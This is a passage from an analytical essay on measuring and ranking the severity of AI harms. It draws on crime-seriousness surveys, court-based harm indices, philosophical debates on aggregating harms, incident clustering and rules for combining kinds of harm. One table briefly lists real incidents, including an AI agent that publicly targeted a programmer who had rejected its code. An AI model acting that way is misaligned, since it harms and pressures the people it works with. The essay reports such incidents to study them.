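| A person steals property worth $10,000 from outside a building | 10.9 |
| An employer refuses to hire a qualified person because of race | 6.4 |
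| A person makes an obscene phone call | 1.9 |
| A person trespasses in someone's backyard | 0.6 |

The killings (V) and the fraud (F) closely resemble items in this list. The breach of health records (P) does not, because the survey had no item about exposed personal data. The phone call and the trespass come closest to an invasion of privacy, but neither is very similar. The best match for the deceitful campaign (M) is probably the bribe, which also corrupts a political decision. The bribe scored higher than the fraud in the list, although both involved the same sum of money.

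Scores for theft rise much more slowly than the amount stolen. Stealing 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars' worth of property from outside a building scored 1.7, 3.6, 6.9 and 10.9. This formula fits them fairly well:

score = (dollars stolen)^0.26

Ten times as much money therefore makes a theft only about 1.8 times as serious. Extending the formula to F's 60 million dollars and adjusting for inflation since 1977 gives F a score of nearly 70, almost twice that of a fatal stabbing. This result is unreliable because it treats 40,000 victims as one and involves a sum more than a thousand times as large as any of these thefts.

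Some of the scores are also inconsistent. Arson that caused $100,000 of damage scored 24.9, while arson that caused $500,000 scored 22.3. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that such reversals may arise because no respondent saw all 204 items.

### Harm or wrongdoing

A more serious problem is that respondents seem to have been rating more than harm. The following crimes each involve one death:

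- A shop owner knowingly sells bad cooking oil and the buyer dies: 17.8
- A reckless driver kills someone: 19.5
- A woman stabs her husband to death: 27.9
- A man stabs his wife to death: 39.2
- A parent beats a young child to death: 47.8

Some of the differences could reflect harm, since a child who is killed loses more years of life than an adult. But a stabbing presumably harms a husband as much as a wife. An attempted murder in which the gun misfired and the victim was unharmed scored 16.4, more than a beating that put a stranger in hospital (11.8), so respondents must have been judging what the attacker tried to do.

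Wolfgang and his colleagues argued that the offender's characteristics affect blame but not the damage to the victim, and that severity should refer to the damage. A severity scale needs that definition. They also cited a 1975 study in which Marc Riedel concluded that intent had little effect on people's ratings, but this is hard to reconcile with the score for the misfired gun.

Later research supports the critics. *Public Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime* reports a 2014 survey in Belgium with 1,278 responses. It describes the public's logic as "more moralist than consequentialist", meaning that people judged crimes more by how wrong they were than by their consequences. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025) adds that surveys have traditionally asked about harmfulness and wrongfulness but often haven't systematically combined them with intent.

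This matters for AI because many AI harms have no obvious culprit. If dosing software kills a patient by mistake, the reckless driver's score of 19.5 seems a better guide than the stabbing's 35.7. A committee that used the stabbing score would be adding blame for an intention that nobody had. If the committee thinks intentional harms deserve a higher level, it should say so explicitly rather than rely on survey scores that already include the difference.

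### Agreement between groups and between individuals

Researchers have repeated the Sellin and Wolfgang study in several countries and found high correlations between groups' ratings. The Bureau of Justice Statistics reviews many of these studies, which suggest that people agree more about which crimes are worse than about how much worse they are.

In 1975, Robert Figlio compared how 216 university students, 524 inmates of a juvenile detention home and 193 inmates of an adult prison rated the severity of crimes. All three groups ranked the crimes in a similar order. They agreed less about how far apart the crimes were in severity, and little about how much harm each crime did. The students' ratings were the most spread out, and the adult prisoners' were the least.

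Tarald Kvålseth's 1980 study of 25 Norwegian students shows how much groups can differ on how far apart crimes are in seriousness. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of Canadians and 0.96 with those of Harvard students, but the scores were related by a power function with an exponent of about 0.6. If the Norwegians rated one crime as 100 times as serious as another, the other groups would typically rate it as only about 16 times as serious (100^0.6). A committee using these surveys to set an exchange rate between harms would therefore get very different rates from different groups, even though the groups' ratings were highly correlated.

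Averages also hide disagreement within groups. Peter Rossi and colleagues asked 200 adults in Baltimore to sort crimes into nine levels of seriousness. The average ratings of black and white respondents had a correlation of 0.89, and those of men and women had a correlation of 0.94. Correlations between each person's ratings and the average for the whole sample ranged from −0.78 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.54. At a correlation of 0.54, the sample average accounts for less than a third of the variation in a person's ratings.

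Rossi and colleagues still saw strong consensus in these results, since 98 per cent of the correlations were positive. That seems fair if consensus means a rough shared sense of which crimes are serious. It is weaker support for a scale, because two people whose ratings correlate positively could still disagree about many of the pairs that a scale has to rank.

How much people disagree also depends on the kind of harm. *Public and police perception of crime seriousness in England and Wales* found strong agreement about violence and less about fraud and burglary. In *First Generation Immigrant Judgements of Offence Seriousness*, Los, Ignatans and Pease found that first-generation immigrants in England and Wales rated offences against the person much as other victims did, but those of Asian origin differed in their ratings of vehicle and property crime.

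People agree most on easy comparisons, such as whether a killing is worse than a bicycle theft, where a scale least needs survey evidence. The boundaries of an AI severity scale depend on harder comparisons, such as whether one death is worse than a loss of 20 million dollars. The crime surveys seldom asked people to compare a few deaths with a huge financial loss.

Most of this evidence is also old. Visschers and Paoli (2025) note in *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime* that policymakers often cite public perceptions as evidence, although researchers have hardly measured them in recent years.

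### Taking the weights from courts

Governments can avoid surveys by using criminal sentences as weights. The Office for National Statistics (2016), the UK's statistics agency, considered public-perception data for its Crime Severity Score. It rejected the alternatives to sentences because the methods were too complex or the data not detailed enough. It argued that sentences reflect how society views crimes, since Parliament makes the sentencing laws on the public's behalf. It calculates each crime's weight from the punishments that courts in England and Wales actually imposed:

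weight = (share jailed × average sentence in days) + (share given community orders × equivalent days) + (share fined × equivalent days)

Suppose courts jail 40 per cent of offenders for an average of 300 days, give 50 per cent a community order that counts as 15 days, and fine 10 per cent an amount that takes 5 days to earn. The weight is 120 + 7.5 + 0.5 = 128.

Statistics Canada's index is simpler. It multiplies the share of convicted offenders who go to prison by their average sentence in days, as Moreau explains in *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index*.

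The Cambridge Crime Harm Index weights each crime by the sentence that guidelines give as the starting point for an adult with no previous convictions, before a judge considers anything that makes the case better or worse. Homicide starts at 15 years, or 5,475 days. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*, a University of Cambridge page, argues that this measures harm better than actual sentences do, because actual sentences depend heavily on an offender's record.

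Ashby's *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity* (2017) lists the Cambridge and UK weights side by side. Statistics Canada's *Examples of weights for the Crime Severity Index* gives the original Canadian weights. All three indices have since been updated, but these figures are enough to compare the methods. Dividing the weight for a killing by the weight for a fraud shows how many frauds equal one killing under each method.

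| Source of the weights | Killing | Fraud | Frauds per killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey | 35.7 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| UK Crime Severity Score | 7,979 | 224 | 36 |
| Canadian Crime Severity Index | 7,042 | 109 | 65 |
| Cambridge Crime Harm Index | 5,475 | 10 | 548 |

The rows don't compare exactly the same crimes. The survey's fraud is a doctor's theft of 10,000 dollars, while the UK and Cambridge figures cover fraud by false representation in general. The UK figure for killing combines murder, manslaughter and infanticide. But the UK and Cambridge rows use the same categories in the same country and still differ by a factor of 15.

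Ashby's explanation is that actual sentences reflect many things that guidelines leave out. Persistent offenders get longer sentences, and minor cases may never reach a court. On the other hand, a guideline's starting point will understate the usual seriousness of a crime that nearly always has aggravating features, such as a vulnerable victim. Ashby finds no reason to prefer either index, and that seems right for counting crime. But the choice has large effects, as with burglary of homes, which accounts for 16.1 per cent of all recorded harm in England and Wales by the UK score and 2.1 per cent by the Cambridge index.

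A crime's legal category can matter as much as the choice of index. Fraud by abuse of position has a Cambridge weight of 252, so 22 such frauds equal one killing, while it takes 548 frauds by false representation to equal one.

The calculation also assumes that two frauds are twice as serious as one, which many people doubt. In a 1974 study by Ken Pease and colleagues, only 32 per cent of 286 people judged two offences of the same type to be exactly twice as serious as one, and 48 per cent judged them to be less than twice as serious.

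None of the court weights depends on how much a particular victim lost, so the ranking of V and F depends on how many crimes F counts as. The UK score makes V about 71 times as serious as F if F counts as one fraud, but F about 560 times as serious as V if it counts as 40,000 frauds. Police rules for counting offences exist to keep records consistent, and they can't show which incident is worse.

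Courts and the public seem to rank crimes similarly. In *Judged seriousness of crime in New Zealand* (1994), 115 residents of Christchurch rated 25 crimes, and their median ratings correlated highly with average sentences. But two measures can correlate highly and still imply very different exchange rates between crimes, as the Norwegian study shows. Sentences, like the survey ratings, also reflect blame as well as harm. The Office for National Statistics warns that its weights are not "a pure ranking of severity".

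### Ratings of online and AI harms

Online harms are closer to P and M than most crimes in these studies are. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*. In every country, ratings rose roughly exponentially from the least to the most severe type of content. But people in different countries disagreed significantly about which types were more severe.

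This is almost the reverse of the result for crime, where groups agreed on the order but disagreed about how far apart the crimes were in severity. The shared curve is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because any set of ratings rises once sorted from lowest to highest. The disagreement about order matters more for a scale, because a company that used one list of priorities everywhere would be following an order that users in some countries reject.

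For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 52 people and had them sort cards to learn what people consider when they judge how severe harmful content is. They identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere.

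Intent appears again, so people seem to mix harm with wrongdoing when they judge online harms too. The four types also fit some incidents better than others. P could count as emotional harm if its victims are distressed, or financial harm if thieves use the records. M is hard to place, because a deceived voter may suffer none of the four.

Some of the newest ratings of AI harms come from experts and language models that apply a rubric. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's language model closely matches human experts, which makes it useful for sorting thousands of reports and suggests that it applies the rubric roughly as a person would. But the match is not evidence that the rubric is right. If the rubric puts one death and a loss of 1 million dollars at the same level, a model that applies it perfectly will too. Ratings from the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed have the same limitation,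 because the rubric had already fixed how the kinds of harm compared before anyone answered.

Researchers could instead ask a language model to rank harms without a rubric. Agreement with the public would then be more interesting, but it still wouldn't independently support the public's ranking, because language models learn from what people have written.

### Whether agreement makes a ranking correct

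Suppose a new survey found that nearly everyone ranked V above P, P above F, and F above M. That result would settle the order under some views of what makes a ranking correct, but not others.

If some harms are worse than others regardless of what anyone thinks, agreement is only evidence, and it can mislead when people share a mistake. The 1977 survey included "two persons willingly engage in a homosexual act", which was then a crime in some states. It scored 1.3, more than twice as much as trespassing in a backyard. Refusing to hire someone because of their race scored 6.4, slightly less than stealing property worth $1,000 from outside a building (6.9). The sample was very large, so these averages precisely measure what Americans thought at the time, but few people would now accept them as measurements of harm.

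Agreement is better evidence when people reach their views independently. Rossi and colleagues found that better-educated people agreed more with the average, and suggested that education exposes people to society's norms. If they are right, people agree partly because they learned the same norms, and they would agree just as much if those norms were mistaken.

One can reasonably argue that a public scale should follow public opinion, because officials have no better claim to decide which harms are worse. This argument is about who should choose, so it gives surveys a role even if they can't discover the true order. But it requires recent answers from the people the scale will cover, about harms like P and M as well as crimes like V and F. It also requires a decision about what to do when people disagree. If 55 per cent rank P above F and 45 per cent rank F above P, a committee can follow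 the majority, but it shouldn't describe the result as a consensus.

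## Weighing many small harms against one grave harm

An earlier calculation ranked the breach of health records (P) above the two killings (V) if each of P's victims would give up more than 47 minutes of life to prevent the breach. The calculation assumed that harms to different people can be added together, which philosophers call aggregation. Many philosophers doubt that this is right when each person on one side has far more to lose than anyone on the other.

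The comparison also depends on what the breach does to its 900,000 victims, as two invented versions illustrate. In the mild version, every victim worries for a day and nothing else happens. In the mixed version, 899,000 people worry for a day, and the other 1,000 lose their job or their family's support because a diagnosis becomes public.

### Adding up every harm

Under full aggregation, every harm counts in proportion to its size, so enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Two deaths divided among 900,000 people come to 1/450,000 of a death each, or the 47 minutes of lost life calculated earlier. That is about a thirtieth of a day, so the mild version of P is worse than V if a day of worry is more than about a thirtieth as bad as losing a day of life. This threshold is low, and the mixed version meets it more easily.

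Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends an even more surprising verdict, that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. The argument is a chain:

- One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations.
- Those mutilations are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries.
- The chain continues down to broken ankles, which are less bad than a larger number of mild sprains.
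- Those sprains are less bad than an even larger number of mild headaches.

If "less bad than" is transitive, one death is less bad than the headaches at the end of the chain. Anyone who disagrees has to reject either transitivity or one of the steps. Norcross points out that rejecting the first step, which may look weakest because death seems special, requires believing that a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

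Carlson (2008) objects in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The argument does at least have a gap. Norcross claims that enough cases of any harm short of the worst can outweigh some worse harm. But a chain of such steps might never reach death, because the steps could shrink, just as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep rising without reaching 1. The gap seems repairable, because Norcross can name a few particular injuries and ask which step fails.

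Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades like this. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many American lives, yet few people think the government must impose one, and drivers gain convenience from higher limits. Drivers' acceptance of the risk does not fully justify this trade, because children and people who die from the extra air pollution have not accepted it.

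Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, makes a similar argument from risk. One death is less bad than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about five of them. If running that risk is less bad than having a headache for a day, one death is less bad than five million such headaches. For P, the test is whether each victim would run a risk of death greater than 1 in 450,000 to avoid the breach.

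### Comparing people one at a time

The best-known case on the other side comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other*, as quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him now, however many people are watching. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

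Scanlon's reason is that we must be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view lets people object only on their own behalf. No viewer loses as much as Jones, and the viewers can't pool their complaints. If we applied the same test to P and V, V would come first in both versions, because nobody in P suffers a loss as great as death.

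The test has a problem even when every harm is a death. Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown, so it is hard to explain with the test why the lifeguard should save the five. Scanlon answers that the lone swimmer's complaint balances that of one of the five, and the other four break the tie.

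Derek Parfit objects to always giving one person an extra year of life rather than giving any number of other people an extra minute each. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) points out that if we do this often enough, everyone ends up worse off. If a million people each have one turn at receiving the year, everyone gains a year, whereas giving the minutes every time would give everyone 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years.

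This seems decisive against using the rule as a standing policy for the same group of people, but weaker against a single choice, in which nobody accumulates more than one minute. Data breaches fall between the two, because a person's complaint is small if their records leak once but may be large if they leak every month.

Scanlon's test is also difficult to apply to a severity scale because it concerns what rescuers should do, not which outcome is worse. Someone could think that spoiling the match for a billion people is worse than an hour of Jones's pain and still think that rescuers owe it to Jones to act. Ranking V above P by badness requires the stronger claim that small harms never add up to something worse than a death.

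### Counting only the harms that are large enough

Many people want numbers to count in some cases and not in others. Frances Kamm's "Principle of Irrelevant Utility" is an early attempt at this. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Rationing irrelevant utilities and inter vs intrapersonal distribution* (2012) explains it with an example. A doctor has enough serum to save only one of two dying patients, A and B. Saving A would leave enough to cure a third person's sore throat, but saving B would not. Kamm thinks the doctor shouldn't choose between A and B based on the sore throat.

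Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, defend this verdict by appeal to fairness. If the sore throat broke the tie, B would lose the 50 per cent chance of living that a coin toss would give. This argument is persuasive, but a death and a sore throat together are still a slightly worse outcome than a death alone.

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) gives the most explicit version of limited aggregation. On this view, each person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. We should then choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

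Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, counts a lesser claim against a stranger's graver one only if the person with the lesser claim could permissibly put their own interest first. By this test, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, because someone may save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life. Since nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, headaches don't count against a death, however many there are.

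Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9 per cent gave this pair of answers, 31.2 per cent thought that neither condition could outweigh a death, and 4.1 per cent thought that both could. The respondents are not typical of the public, and the result concerns whom to save, but it shows that the view appeals to more than the few philosophers who defend it in print.

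By Voorhoeve's test, a day of worry plainly doesn't count against a death. Losing a job or one's family might. The three views therefore treat the two versions of P differently:

| View | Mild version of P against V | Mixed version of P against V |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | P is worse if a day of worry is more than 1/450,000 as bad as a death | P is worse at an even lower figure for the day of worry |
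| No aggregation | V takes priority | V takes priority |
| Limited aggregation | V takes priority | P can take priority if the 1,000 serious harms count and together outweigh two deaths; the other 899,000 people don't affect the answer |

So anyone who favours limited aggregation needs to know how the harm is spread among the victims. The MIT rubric's privacy levels depend mostly on the number of exposed records, which is not enough to show this.

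### Problems with a cut-off

Norcross's chain also makes it hard to say which harms are too small to count against a death. Suppose a committee decides that 30 days of severe anxiety is the smallest harm that can count. Then 29 days of severe anxiety for a billion people would be less bad than one death, but 30 days for some finite number of people would be worse. Every cut-off has this problem, because there is always a slightly smaller harm below it.

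On Voorhoeve's view, whether a harm counts depends on the harm it is weighed against. Headaches count against a sprained ankle, and sprains count against a broken one, but headaches don't count against a death. The view therefore accepts every step of the chain but rejects the conclusion that enough headaches outweigh a death. Tomlin argues in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) that this is a minor problem for a view about whom to save, since "ought to be chosen over" needn't be transitive. The problem is much more serious for a view about which outcome is worse, such as Larry Temkin's version.

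Suppose a committee judges that ten billion headaches are worse than a million broken legs, that the broken legs are worse than one death, and that the death is worse than the headaches. No severity scale can represent all three judgments, because they form a cycle. A committee that wants limited aggregation in a scale therefore has to accept a fixed cut-off, with its odd results at the boundary, or stop ranking all harms in one order.

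Voorhoeve's rule runs into more trouble when people in the same group face different harms. Tomlin describes a lifeboat crew who can save 100 people from mild impairment or ten people from severe impairment. They head for the 100, then learn that someone in that group is dying. On one reading of the rule, the mild impairments no longer count, because they are too slight compared with a death. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn round. Adding a dying person to the group has made it less worth saving. Tomlin considers other readings, but each also has unacceptable results.

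Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, thinks the biggest problem is one that Joe Horton raised in 2018. Suppose that lost limbs can count against a death but lost fingers can't, and that a hospital faces these choices:

- It can save one life or five limbs. If four limbs match a life, it should save the limbs.
- It can prevent 100 cases of paraplegia or save 1,000 fingers. If four fingers match one case, it should save the fingers.
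- It can save the life and prevent the paraplegia, or save the limbs and the fingers. Now it should choose the life and the paraplegia, although each of them lost when compared separately.

In the combined choice, Hart matches the five limbs with the paraplegia, because those harms are closest in size. The paraplegia outweighs the limbs, and the fingers don't count, so nothing is left to outweigh the death. Hart argues that every form of limited aggregation has such reversals but that they are acceptable, because the presence of one claim can affect how much another matters. Similarly, a football team with the better player in every position can lose to a team whose players work well together.

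That defence is reasonable for a hospital that must accept or refuse whole groups of patients, but it is weaker for people who rate incidents, because they often choose which events to group together.

### What counts as one incident

How incidents are grouped affects their ratings on any scale with levels, even if the scale's writers accept full aggregation. Under the MIT rubric, P is level 3. Two breaches of that size, with different victims, are each level 3 if an agency rates them separately. If it rates them as one incident exposing 1.8 million people, they are level 4, although the total harm is the same.

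The agency could rate a single event, a cluster of events with a common cause, a product, or a year of the product's use. Most AI frameworks rate single events. Gomez and colleagues wanted to know what this misses, so they designed a procedure that can also rate clusters. It asks about eight things in order:

1. Causation: did AI help cause the incident?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military systems?
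3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors rate them as one cluster.
5. Severity: does the harm belong to a recognised category and reach level 4 or 5?
6. Spread: does containing it require international coordination?
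7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident for international coordination, to send an alert so that countries can share information or support, or to discard it. A "yes" to the third question is enough for escalation. Without one, an incident generally has to reach level 4 and spread across borders to be escalated.

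The researchers applied the procedure to ten incidents, then varied details such as how many countries were affected.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude Code; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
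| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody confirmed a role for AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Cases can be discarded for reasons other than low severity. The targeting systems were out of scope, and in the school shooting AI was a possible means of detection rather than a cause.

The deepfakes and the chatbots were the hardest to rate. Thousands of users, acting separately, made about 6,700 deepfake images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues suggest one image might be level 2 or 3. The chatbot case had no starting event. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For a single conversation, nobody can tell whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot.

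Neither figure is a count of people harmed. One person may appear in many images, and some of the 500,000 would have had the same symptoms if they had never used ChatGPT.

The paper reports that the deepfakes and the chatbot case passed the severity test because of clustering. That is hard to reconcile with their scores, which were below level 4 for every kind of harm. Perhaps the assessors judged the clusters severe as a whole and disregarded the scale's numerical descriptions, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

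Based on the scores alone, both incidents should have failed the test. Clustering raises the number of events or victims, which helps only if the scale has a number for that kind of harm. If no anchor covers distress or loss of dignity, a million cases rate no higher than a single case. The deceitful campaign (M) had the same problem and stayed at level 2 even though it deceived 30 million voters. The procedure also had no rule for combining several level 3 ratings.

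The test is better evidence of where such a procedure fails than of how often it succeeds, because the researchers chose the incidents and made the judgments themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

They also suggest raising the severity when the victims are vulnerable. A chatbot that reinforces delusions, for example, poses a different risk to someone who already has psychosis. This would matter especially under limited aggregation, because a few users might suffer harms large enough to count against a death even if most users are barely harmed.

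### Grouping incidents with a shared cause

The idea of clustering comes partly from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms. Its detailed rules require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. They also set numerical thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients or 10 per cent of users, and more than 24 hours of disruption.

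Suppose a faulty update causes five outages at a bank, each affecting 30,000 different clients. No single outage reaches the threshold for clients, but together they affect 150,000. Without the grouping rule, a firm could stay below the threshold just because its failure was spread over several outages.

The rule needs a time window, and any choice of window is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a chatbot fault harms 40,000 new people each month and the threshold is 100,000. The same fault falls below the threshold over two months, with 80,000 people harmed, but exceeds it over three, with 120,000. Gomez and colleagues propose different windows for different kinds of cause, which may fit each kind better, but the length of each window is still somewhat arbitrary.

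Someone also has to decide what counts as a shared cause. A cause defined narrowly, such as "a bug in version 4.1", produces small clusters, while one defined broadly, such as "people confide in chatbots", could combine millions of conversations at several companies into one incident. To find the larger clusters, an agency would need data from all of those companies, and even that may not be enough. Gomez and colleagues think AI companies' data would not have revealed the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered.

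Grouping incidents can also bias comparisons between kinds of harm. If an agency rates a year of data breaches together but rates killings one attack at a time, only the breaches will move up the severity scale. Using a year of each would be fairer. Even then, a popular product will tend to have a higher total than a rarely used one that is more dangerous per use, so the agency would also need to look at the rate of harm.

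### Tolerance limits for harms that never stop

Clustering still assumes separate events to group. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots, which happens in many countries all the time and so always meets the procedure's tests for spread. If an agency escalates it, the alert will never end and staff will learn to ignore it, but if the agency doesn't, it will miss a serious harm.

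They propose setting a tolerance limit, as financial firms do for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses rise well above the usual level. For chatbots, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm would similarly trigger an alert.

Setting a tolerance limit would first require companies to measure the same thing. OpenAI counted users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential" and found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. Those figures can't be added together or compared. Both also come from one-off studies, but a tolerance limit needs continuous monitoring. Without common standards, each company would in effect choose its own baseline.

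Another drawback of an alarm that responds only to change is that it treats the existing level of harm as normal. If the baseline is 0.07 per cent of users, half a million people a week can show these signs indefinitely without setting it off. If the number of users doubles and the percentage stays the same, a million people a week will show them and the alarm still won't go off.

The Bank of England's rules require firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, whether or not it is unusual. An agency could likewise set an absolute limit on harm from chatbots, but it would have to decide how much harm to tolerate. Someone who accepts full aggregation would base the limit on the total distress among all users, while someone who prefers limited aggregation would look mainly at how many users became seriously ill or died, and might ignore mild distress however many people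 felt it.

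## Combining several kinds of harm in one case

Each of the four incidents caused mainly one kind of harm, but real incidents often cause several. Suppose that in incident A, criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's network. Two patients die, people lose 60 million dollars, and the health records of 900,000 people leak. Incident A combines the kinds of harm caused by the killings (V), the fraud (F) and the breach (P). Incident B is a fraud that costs 120 million dollars and does no other harm.

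These are their levels on the MIT rubric:

| Incident | Financial loss | Physical harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A combining rule turns a row of ratings like these into one level or score. Many rules are possible, and whether A or B is rated worse depends on the rule.

### Common rules and what they ignore

| Rule | A | B | Worse | What it needs | What it ignores |
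|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | 3 | 4 | B | Levels that match across kinds of harm | Every kind of harm except the worst |
| Sum | 9 | 6 | A | Matched levels, with steps of known size | Whether the harm is concentrated or spread out |
| Average | 3 | 2 | A | The same as the sum | The same as the sum, and sometimes how many kinds of harm occurred |
| Weighted sum, with financial loss counting five times | 21 | 22 | B | Steps of known size and a weight for each kind | Whether the harm is concentrated or spread out |
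| Number of kinds at level 3 or above | 3 | 1 | A | A matched cut-off for each kind | How far each harm is from the cut-off |
| Number of kinds at level 4 or above | 0 | 1 | B | A matched cut-off for each kind | How far each harm is from the cut-off |
| Fixed priority, physical harm first | 3 | 1 | A | Order within each kind, and an order of the kinds | Every other kind, unless there is a tie |
| Fixed priority, financial loss first | 3 | 4 | B | Order within each kind, and an order of the kinds | Every other kind, unless there is a tie |

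MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest-level rule. The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on the size of the steps between levels. But it ranks a $120 million fraud above an incident that caused a $60 million loss, two deaths and a huge breach. Several ratings of 3 also never add up to a 4, which was part of the problem with the deepfake and chatbot cases that Gomez and colleagues tested.

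The rule also conflicts with Strong Pareto, a principle that Hedden and Muñoz (2023) defend in *Dimensions of value* as a minimum for anyone who believes in several kinds of value. Applied to harm, it means that an incident that is worse in one way and at least as bad in every other is worse overall. If B had also killed 150 people and exposed two million health records, its ratings would be 4, 4, 4, but the highest-level rule would still give it a 4 overall.

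Some philosophers reject Strong Pareto. Chang argues that more of a good thing can spoil a balance, as a murder-mystery epilogue would make *Pride and Prejudice* worse. Hedden and Muñoz answer that if balance matters, it is one of the things to rate. Chang's objection also has little force for harms, since a fraud doesn't become less bad because it also kills people. Hsieh's idea of clumpy values conflicts with the principle too, because two B essays count as equally good even if one is better in every respect. Clumpiness might justify ignoring an extra ten dollars lost per victim, but it wouldn't justify ignoring 150 deaths.

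If two incidents have the same highest level, the rater can break the tie by comparing their second-highest levels, then their third-highest if those also match. An incident rated 4, 4, 4 then ranks above one rated 4, 1, 1. This works for a sorted list, but if each incident must be given a single level, both are still rated 4.

Adding up the scores lets harms accumulate, but it can count the same harm twice. The incident data behind *AI Harmonics* have separate categories for "emotional and psychological" harm and "psychological" harm. If raters scored a victim's distress under both, the sum would count it twice, while the highest level would stay the same. Whoever draws up the categories therefore affects the result, even unintentionally.

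The average ranks incidents in the same order as the sum if raters score every incident on the same kinds of harm. If they leave some kinds blank, an additional harm can lower the average. For example, a fraud with a single rating of 4 has an average of 4. If it also causes distress rated 2, the average falls to 3, which makes the fraud look less severe.

Weights are another form of exchange rate, and they are hard to choose in the abstract. The weighted sum's ranking of A and B changes when financial loss counts more than four times as much as each of the other two kinds of harm. But people can't sensibly judge whether financial loss is four times as important as physical harm without knowing what the levels stand for, because one step up the scale might mean another injury or another thousand deaths.

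SB 53 uses a simple version of counting, in which an incident must cross at least one of two thresholds to qualify as a catastrophe. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys property worth 900 million dollars crosses neither, although it comes close to both.

A fixed priority order needs the least from the data. For example, the rater might compare physical harm first and consider money only to break a tie, so nobody has to decide how many dollars match a death. But wide levels produce many ties. On the MIT rubric, 2 deaths and 90 deaths are both level 3, so an incident with 2 deaths would rank above one with 90 if it involved a larger fraud, even if a committee chose the rule to put lives first.

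### How labels change the sum

The sum ranks A as worse than B, by 9 to 6, but relabelling the levels can reverse the order, as it did with the averages in the expert survey. If the labels are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, A scores 300 and B scores 1,002, so B ranks as worse.

Suppose each level is *k* times as bad as the one below. With level 1 set to 1, the scores are:

- A: 3*k*²
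- B: *k*³ + 2

Suppose each level is *k* times as bad as the one below, with *k* above 1. A and B are then equally bad when *k* is 1 + √3, or about 2.73. A is worse if *k* is smaller, and B is worse if *k* is larger. On a scale with tenfold steps, like the one intended for nuclear accidents, B would be worse. An ordinal scale has no value for *k*, so adding up its levels amounts to choosing a value without saying so.

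Even knowing *k* wouldn't be enough to rank the cases reliably, because each level covers a wide range. At two rates used earlier, 20 million dollars a death and 45 dollars a record, A is as bad as a loss of 40 + 60 + 40.5 = 140.5 million dollars, which is worse than B's 120 million. But a fraud of 5 billion dollars would have the same ratings as B and be far worse than A. So at these rates, no rule that uses only the levels can rank A correctly against both frauds. When the amounts are known, it is better to combine them before assigning a level.

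### Arrow's theorem with kinds of harm as voters

A better rule may not solve these problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits what any rule can do with rankings alone. The theorem was about combining voters' rankings, but the same mathematics applies to combining rankings of incidents from worst to least bad, with one ranking for each kind of harm.

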